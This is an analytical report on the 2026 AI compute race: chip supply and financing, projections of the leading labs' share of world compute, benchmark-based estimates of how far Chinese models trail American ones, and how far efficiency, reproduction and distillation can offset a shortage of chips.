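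A company that designs its own chips depends less on Nvidia's choices and prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's latest TPU costs 44 per cent less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, which is about as fast. DeepMind also doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI concludes that DeepMind may pay under $1 for an hour of H100-equivalent compute, less than half of what OpenAI pays for rented Nvidia chips. But Google still relies on TSMC to make its chips, and TPUs compete with Nvidia's chips for the same wafers and packaging, which is why Google could miss its target.

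Amazon and Google, which together supply 11 of the 14.8 gigawatts, have another reason to favour Anthropic because they own part of it. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in the company, with $5 billion paid at once and the rest tied to milestones. Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, so some of Amazon's investment will return to it as payments for cloud computing. Amazon also gets a large customer for its Trainium chips and a share of any profits, while Anthropic gets up to 5 gigawatts that Amazon might otherwise have offered to someone else.

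Nvidia has the opposite interest, because a few very large buyers with chips of their own could eventually do without it. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argues that this is why Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, steers scarce GPUs towards young cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Crusoe and invests in less established AI labs (龙). Patel is interpreting Huang's motives, but Nvidia has a strong motive, because Google and Amazon are among its biggest customers and also its most serious competitors. Of all the ways suppliers ration chips, this one most helps a developer that is behind.

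### How revenue turns into chips, and chips into revenue

A developer with more revenue can sign larger contracts and borrow against them. The extra chips increase its revenue further by letting it serve more customers with fewer interruptions and build better models that sell for more. A developer short of chips can lose customers, which leaves it with less revenue to buy more. In April 2026, limits and outages at Anthropic were driving some business customers to competitors, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) adds that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, so even a well-run one can guess wrong.

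*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) finds that the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. Chips didn't determine how that revenue was split. Anthropic began the year with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute, but by the end of July its annualized revenue was $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic also lost far less business to its outages than it gained elsewhere. Strong demand for a company's product can make up for a shortage of chips, at least for a while.

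Expensive credit could break the loop. In the TPU deal, most of the debt that Broadcom guarantees, $24 billion, pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the $4.5 billion it doesn't guarantee pays 8.5 per cent. At 8.5 per cent, the $24 billion would cost $660 million more per year. The guarantee explains only part of that difference, because the investors who lent at 5.75 per cent also get their money back first. Epoch AI concludes from the deal that finance is unlikely to be what limits the leading developers in the near term. But The Information, reporting on a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, calls capital the main bottleneck.

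Both can be right, because Anthropic has Broadcom and Google as guarantors, while smaller companies often have to borrow on their own credit. A developer that is behind probably needs a guarantor too, but the companies with the strongest credit are already heavily exposed to the leaders. Broadcom has since agreed to cover losses on a further $63 billion lease for Anthropic, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

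Falling prices are another danger. Dylan Patel says the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about sixtyfold a year. Competition forces developers to pass much of that saving on to customers, so a developer's revenue grows only if people buy far more AI work or move to newer models at higher prices, as they have so far. A developer with second-best models has less protection, because it has to compete on price when customers can get the same quality elsewhere.

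The shortage has also weakened the loop. According to Dina, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, as the company rented expensive capacity at short notice. Anthropic expects to replace this with cheaper capacity on long contracts as new data centres open.

The third risk is that the bills from those long contracts are fixed, while revenue could fall. Anthropic has told investors that it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Spread evenly from October 2026, the $448 billion is about $105 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Its revenue can easily grow enough to cover these bills if demand keeps rising, but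 most of its customers pay for what they use and could leave at short notice.

A fall in demand would make the contracts ruinous, but a fall in rents alone probably would not, since five-year prices were already less than half of short-term prices in autumn 2026. Some deals can be ended early. Either side can cancel the SpaceX lease with 90 days' notice, for example, though this also allows SpaceX to take its chips back when Anthropic needs them most.

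### How large could the leaders' share become?

Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI offers a simple illustration of where that could lead. Suppose the two have 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year (4 ÷ 3 = 1.33). It doubles to 40 per cent after ln 2 ÷ ln 1.33, or about 2.4 years, and passes 80 per cent after 4.8. With the world's compute set at 100 to begin with, and no chips retired, the figures are:

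| Year | World | Two leaders | Everyone else | Leaders' share of the total | Leaders' share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% | 95% |

Everyone else's compute grows in all five years. It nearly triples in the first and still grows by 28 per cent in the fifth, when the leaders take almost every new chip. In the sixth year the leaders would need 81,920 units, but the world would have only 72,900, so the pattern cannot last that long.

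Dylan Patel expects something similar, and slightly sooner. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he predicts that the two companies will outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. According to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, he expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with the two companies taking half of new capacity by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so that half would soon provide more computing power than all the older machines.

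However, the other half of the new chips would be just as good. A company that takes half of each year's additions can approach half of the total but never pass it. To hold most of the world's compute by 2028, the two would have to take well over half of that year's new chips, many of which other buyers have already reserved.

The growth rates in Epoch AI's illustration also need checking against newer data. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson, finds that the world's total grew about 3.3-fold a year on average from 2022, but that includes a surge in 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grows 2.6-fold a year and the leaders still quadruple theirs, they will hold 40 per cent of it in 1.6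 years. If slower supply holds them to threefold growth, that will take nearly five years. The slower case looks more likely the longer the shortage lasts, because the leaders already get such a large share of new chips that TSMC's production limits are starting to restrict their growth too.

Once the leaders can no longer take a larger share of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the whole industry's. For them to keep quadrupling it every year, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double annually, even after allowing for better chips. Doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8 per cent of today's world economic output. Projected growth is much slower. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion in 2026 and just over $1 trillion in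 2027, and this spending already takes up most of their operating profits.

Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy dramatically. Otherwise the leaders' compute would keep growing, but more slowly. Even if spending stayed flat, each year's purchases would add to the stock for several years, and newer chips would do more work for the same money.

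## How far behind the leaders are the other developers?

A shortage of chips matters less if it leaves a developer only slightly behind. Estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the leaders in 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to about eight months, and testers sometimes gave very different figures for the same model.

Most estimates of how far a follower is behind the leader are of calendar lag, the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. If a Chinese model released in July is as good as an American one released in February, the lag is five months. Calendar lag doesn't measure how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which depends on how fast the follower improves from here.

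### How testers score a model

To measure a lag, testers need to put models from different years on one scale. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) cannot do this for long, because it is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Epoch AI fits these values to all the scores it has. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150.

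The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), applies a similar method to individual tasks, but leaves out the slope. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ). CAISI reports capability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time.

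On Arena, a public website, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena calculates ratings from the votes. Here too, a rating 400 points higher means ten times the odds, in this case of winning a vote.

### What they found

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months up to the beginning of 2026, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI found the last date on which the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

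Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap a lot because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points between January and late May 2026. Its earlier figures, for January 2023 to October 2025, were three months and about 7 points.

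CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed at the level of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent on Arena in March, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that this model, Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503. The Chinese runner-up, Dola-Seed-2.0, was therefore about 40 points lower and would win roughly 44 per cent of direct votes between the two.

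That is close, but the percentage means very little, because adding 1,000 points to every Arena rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing the odds between models. The Arena gap had also grown since February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by only 0.4 per cent.

Epoch AI's scores up to mid-August 2026 can be used to compare more developers. The lags below follow its one-point rule and are measured back from 13 August.

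| Developer | Best model | Released | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | none |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | none |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157.1 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 5 months |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 5 months |
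| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 6 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 9 months |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 147.8 | 12 months |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | 16 months |

Most of these scores could be off by two or three points, so the order in the middle of the table is uncertain. Still, Moonshot and Alibaba were about level with SpaceXAI and Meta, which have far more chips. A developer's lag grows while it prepares a model and drops on the day of release. Google, for example, was also five months behind that week, but its Gemini 4 was back among the leaders by December.

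### Why 8 points can mean four months or seven

The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, open-weight models that are 8 points behind should lag by nearly seven months (8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years), but Epoch AI reports a lag of four months.

This is partly because the frontier moves in jumps, when a company releases a better model. On 24 April 2026, for example, the best open-weight model in the scores behind the four-month estimate was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. The best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro, released the day before, with 159.4.

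- The gap was 7.8 points, which at 14 points a year would be 6.6 months.
- The frontier had passed Kimi K2.6's level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag was really 5.2 months.
- Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, so the frontier went 1.9 points past Kimi K2.6's level in a single day. It gained the other 5.9 points over the next five months, at almost exactly 14 points a year.

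Dividing the whole gap by 14 treats those first 1.9 points as if they had taken time too. Similarly, the release of GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap from 6.1 to 7.8 points overnight, while the lag grew by one day.

The other part comes from the statistical rule for counting a match. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from randomly redrawn benchmark scores, and counted an older closed model as matched if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If it had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. So jumps account for roughly one of the three missing months and the 5 per cent rule for the other two. Six months seems the better estimate, because the rule can count an open-weight model as equal when it is probably worse.

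### The case of Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, is the best evidence that a Chinese developer has caught up. It ranked first in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Arena's text ranking, it beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

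In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) measured Kimi K3's lag in the same way on two indexes. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months. On Epoch AI's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months, because Kimi K3 scored between two OpenAI models released in February and March. That estimate used a preliminary score of 155.5, but Epoch AI's later score of 157.3 falls between the same two models.

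The blogger prefers Epoch AI's index because the other index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Moonshot also chose a narrow range of tests. It published 35 results, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. The list had no tests of hacking or long documents and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

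CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model's hacking skills and published the results a week after its release, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also tried to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but never managed to run its own code on the target. The best American models did so in about 20 cases. The differences are large, but they cover only one skill, and the testers call their results preliminary.

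### Why the results disagree

CAISI's results for two models show how much depends on the test:

| Test | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | public | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | public | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 78% | 44% |
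| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 79% | 46% |

Differences between models look smaller on easy tests. By CAISI's formula, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro amounts to 43 percentage points on tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, but only nine on tasks it solves 90 per cent of the time, because GPT-5.5 can't score above 100 per cent.

Developers can also tune their models to public tests, or train on the questions by accident. Two software engineering tests show different gaps: 7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 34 on PortBench, which is private. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. On tests DeepSeek chose itself, V4 Pro matched models only two months older.

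But tuning cannot fully explain the gaps, because the hacking test is public and has the widest one. Hacking and rewriting a program both take many steps, which gives a weaker model more chances to go wrong.

Arena votes make the differences between models look even smaller. Most people ask for things that any good model can do, so they judge tone and layout, and few of them can check a proof. Kimi K3's web pages may have been the best, and the votes are reasonable evidence of which model people will like, but they are poor evidence of how well a model does hard research or engineering.

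### Is CAISI's method fair?

CAISI's figures are among the least favourable to Chinese developers, and there are good reasons to question them. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on AI chips, so it is not neutral. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. CAISI also limits how much text a model may process on each agent task and runs every model in the same simple agent software, which could hold back a model tuned for other tools.

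The weights matter even more. CAISI weights five fields equally, and it tested V4 Pro's hacking and abstract reasoning with one benchmark each. Those two benchmarks and PortBench, which is half of the software field, carry about half the weight of the nine tests V4 Pro took. V4 Pro also trailed GPT-5.5 by the most on these three. CAISI had to estimate the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

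In its defence, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it knew the results. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty setup is unlikely. Epoch AI's index, which uses a different mix of tests and a different formula, gives V4 Pro a score of 149.2, very close to GPT-5's. Based on Epoch AI's scores, GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind at release, slightly more than CAISI's estimate of six months.

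CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's capability therefore seems about right. Its estimate of an eight-month lag is less certain, because it counts from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, and the frontier barely advanced until November. Epoch AI counts from when the leaders surpassed that level, which puts V4 Pro five to seven months behind.

### Models that stay inside the company

All these lags are calculated from release dates, but developers finish models before they release them. If a leader holds a model back for three months and a follower for two weeks, the measured lag is two and a half months too short.

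Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not to its final version, according to the blogger scaling01. Selected organisations got access on 7 April, and Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of similar strength, in June. Scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index. The best public model in late February scored 156.2, so the true frontier may have been almost five points above the public one. OpenAI closed most of that gap in April by releasing GPT-5.5 Pro.

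This has little effect on calendar lag. Counting Mythos Preview from February would lengthen Kimi K3's lag by only nine days, because Kimi K3 is well below Mythos Preview and a public OpenAI model had passed Kimi K3's level by 5 March. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, raises the lag of Kimi K2.6 from under two months to about six because of Mythos. That is too much for calendar lag, but it may be a fair guess at how far ahead Anthropic was. The blogger's trend line has Chinese models reaching Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, eleven months after that model's limited release.

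Counting unreleased models widens the measured gap more in some fields than in others. CAISI was able to test the unreleased Mythos Preview, which scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, the Chrome test, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best model, from 20 points to 36. On PortBench, including it makes almost no difference because GPT-5.5 was already about as good.

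### Did the gap widen or narrow in 2026?

The gap with the leaders narrowed until about September. In Epoch AI's scores, the best Chinese model was 8.6 points below the frontier on 1 January, 10.7 in late April and 5.2 after Kimi K3 came out in July. The April peak is doubtful because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in, and its May version had the same two models only 7.8 points apart. The lags CAISI reported also fell, from eight months in April to six in June.

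Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, reports the gap as a percentage. According to China Daily, the gap fell from 15 per cent early in the year to 9 per cent in May and about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives the June figure as 6 per cent. These percentages have the same weakness as Stanford's, but they moved in the same direction as the better measures.

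The leaders then released a new generation of models. 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that in early December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon scored 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

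Some of that drop comes from a change in the test. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding harder engineering and science tasks and more private questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. 祁 thinks the new version is fairer, and the results on PortBench and FrontierMath support this. If it is fairer, part of the 18-point gap already existed and the old index missed it. The gap was probably wider in December than in the summer, and may well have been wider than in January, but a drop partly caused by a new index is weak evidence for either.

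## Can better methods or copying make up for a lack of chips?

The best Chinese models trail the leaders by months, even though most of their developers have far less compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether such companies could make up the whole difference by using their chips more efficiently. It used the example of Anthropic, which spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI assumes that a "compute-poor" developer has to overcome a tenfold gap, though Anthropic outspent each company individually by more than that.

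A better method narrows that gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10. If the follower finds a way to get twice as much out of each chip, its 10 units do the work of 20, and the leader is only five times ahead. Once the leader adopts the same method, the two have the equivalent of 200 and 20, and the leader is ten times ahead again.

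A developer that is behind can invent its own methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Epoch AI thinks that only invention could put it ahead, and that both kinds of copying mainly help it catch up.

### Does scarcity breed better methods?

John Villasenor made the best-known case for invention in early 2025, writing for the Brookings Institution after the release of DeepSeek-R1. "Scarcity fosters innovation," he wrote, in a passage that IAPS quotes. He argued that American chip controls had pushed Chinese companies to find training methods that need little computing power, and that once China can also make leading chips, it will have both the methods and the compute.

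DeepSeek is the main evidence for this. Epoch AI singles out two of its methods:

- Multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory. As a language model writes, it stores data about every earlier token (a word or part of a word), and in a long conversation this data fills much of the chip's memory. MLA compresses it, so the same chip can serve more users or handle longer texts.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The older approach trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well the first should do. With GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and the average of those attempts replaces the estimate. If three of eight answers are right, the average is 0.375, and training strengthens the three that beat it and weakens the other five.

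IAPS adds that DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, matched GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. But GPT-4 came out in early 2023, and methods had improved everywhere in the meantime. IAPS also attributes part of the saving to better Nvidia chips. The comparison shows how much cheaper it had become to train a model of that quality, but it gives little evidence of how much of the saving came from scarcity.

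A poorer developer has good reason to take more chances, because a risky idea that fails in a small training run wastes much less than one that fails in a run many times larger. The leaders may therefore prefer methods they trust. Albergotti thinks the shortage can also help American developers by forcing them to focus, as OpenAI did when it gave up Sora. That may be true, but it helps the leaders too, so it doesn't narrow the gap.

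The main counterargument is that finding better methods also takes compute, for the experiments that already use up most of a developer's research budget. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Anthropic wants tighter export controls on China and has an interest in arguing that chips are decisive, but this point fits the spending shown in the smaller developers' own accounts.

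Some methods also save more compute at larger scale. Epoch AI's example is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. If a new method doubled the value of the follower's 10 units and tripled the value of the leader's 100, the two would have the equivalent of 20 and 300, and the gap would grow from tenfold to fifteenfold.

The leaders can also pay more for talent. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI still finds about a twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living. Most of the biggest advances have also come from companies with plenty of chips. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with compute, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI concedes that some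 of these ideas may not have needed many chips at the time.

IAPS replies to Villasenor that if having less compute were an advantage, governments would tax imports of AI chips, companies would sell theirs, and universities would produce more and more of the advances. This refutes the idea that scarcity helps a developer overall, but Villasenor claimed only that the benefit would come later, when China also has chips. That benefit wouldn't be limited to China. DeepSeek published both its MLA and GRPO methods, so any American developer can use them on more chips.

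### How quickly can a follower reproduce an advance?

Reproducing someone else's advance is often quick. Google DeepMind showed in late 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins very accurately, but it did not publish the details until July 2021. A small academic team knew the general design but had to work out the rest, including the exact architecture and training methods. It had its own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80 per cent on a standard measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used about half as much training compute as DeepMind.

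Reasoning models spread faster still. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI has heard informally that Anthropic had a reasoning model working about two weeks after o1 was announced. OpenAI had probably finished o1 well before announcing it, which would make the true delays longer than these figures.

Rivals learn a lot just from knowing that something works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one had done it. Rivals also learn from papers, from gossip between researchers and from the people they hire. This lets a follower avoid testing some of the ideas that lead nowhere.

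Copying still leaves the follower with most of its costs, as MiniMax's and Zhipu's heavy spending on experiments shows. Even a developer that knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader would move further ahead. Leaders also gain ideas and researchers from others, since they read the academic literature, can take apart any open-weight model, and hire people from universities and smaller companies.

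Economists who study such spillovers consider them important, but the effects they measure are modest. Epoch AI cites one estimate that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a company's own market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. Epoch AI admits that market value is a poor stand-in for compute, but an effect of this size is hard to reconcile with a tenfold saving in compute.

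Reproducing advances seems better at keeping a lag constant than at closing it. A developer that needs four to seven months to reproduce each advance will stay four to seven months behind as long as the advances keep coming. Many of the lags measured for the best Chinese models in 2026 fall in that range, though two examples are too few to prove that reproduction time explains them.

### How distillation works

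Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It began as a way of making small models out of large ones. In the original technique, which three Google researchers described in 2015, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to all the possible answers. A language model, for example, calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "the capital of Australia is", it might give 95 per cent to Canberra and 3 per cent to Sydney. The student learns more from each example by matching all of these probabilities than it would from the right answer alone.

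Rivals cannot do this with Claude or GPT, because customers see only the finished text. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that what people now call distillation is training on synthetic data. A developer collects questions that cover some skill, gets a stronger model to answer them, throws out the bad answers and trains its own model to predict the good ones token by token. The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, since a model learns little from a bare result about how to reach it.

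Distillation can use small amounts of data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

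Distillation also helps a developer that is short of chips because the leader's chips generate the answers. A company that has money but can't buy enough hardware can instead pay for answers as it needs them and use each one many times. Lambert thinks a Chinese company can access a banned model much more easily than it can smuggle in tens of thousands of GPUs and set them up.

### How much compute does it save?

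DeepSeek ran the clearest experiment itself when it distilled R1 into smaller Qwen2.5 models. It used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all, which is very little by the standards of language model training. Epoch AI gives the results on three tests, two of mathematics (AIME and MATH) and one of science (GPQA Diamond):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
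|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student model is much smaller.

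The smallest student keeps 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on the harder AIME. Its score on GPQA is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

How much compute distillation saves also depends on the test. Epoch AI finds that a model trained without distillation would need several times as much pre-training compute (the compute used in the long first stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of text) to do as well on GPQA. It would need at least a hundred times as much to do as well on MATH. This gap suggests that results on a few narrow tests can make distillation look better than it is.

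Epoch AI therefore looked for models that had kept a broader range of skills, and found two rough clues. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so it explains at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large ones they come from, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 per cent of the time. Neither comparison measures compute directly, and votes tend to understate differences between models.

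From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. If distillation cut the compute needed to a third, for example, the leader's advantage would shrink from 10 times to about 3.3 times, or from 3.3 doublings of compute to 1.7. Because returns to compute diminish, a gap of that size would partly explain why developers with a tenth of the compute can be months behind instead of years.

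Distillation comes closer to passing Epoch AI's test than invention or reproduction does, because a follower can learn more from a stronger model than a leader can from a weaker one. But the follower still has a lot to do. Distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse on other tasks, and OpenAI's small models often struggle to recall facts. Adding a teacher model's answers sometimes makes a student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

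Reinforcement learning is the most serious limit on what a follower can gain by copying. At this stage the student model has to learn from its own attempts at a task, and generating them uses most of the compute, so a follower needs its own chips. Developers have expanded this stage a great deal since 2024, and Lambert concludes that distillation contributes less to the finished model than it used to. He thinks it helps most when a model enters a new field, such as research physics, where American models are far ahead and good first examples are hard to get any other way. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that distillation gives reasoning a good start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

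### The dispute over American models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. Anthropic said that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release.

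Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extended the accusation to seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
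| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

If each exchange used 10,000 tokens, as Lambert has suggested for such traffic, Alibaba's total would be 1.5 trillion tokens, nearly 400 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1. But the number of exchanges doesn't reliably show how much training data a company got. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Some of the companies also had Claude write code for their research, which is useful to them but is not distillation.

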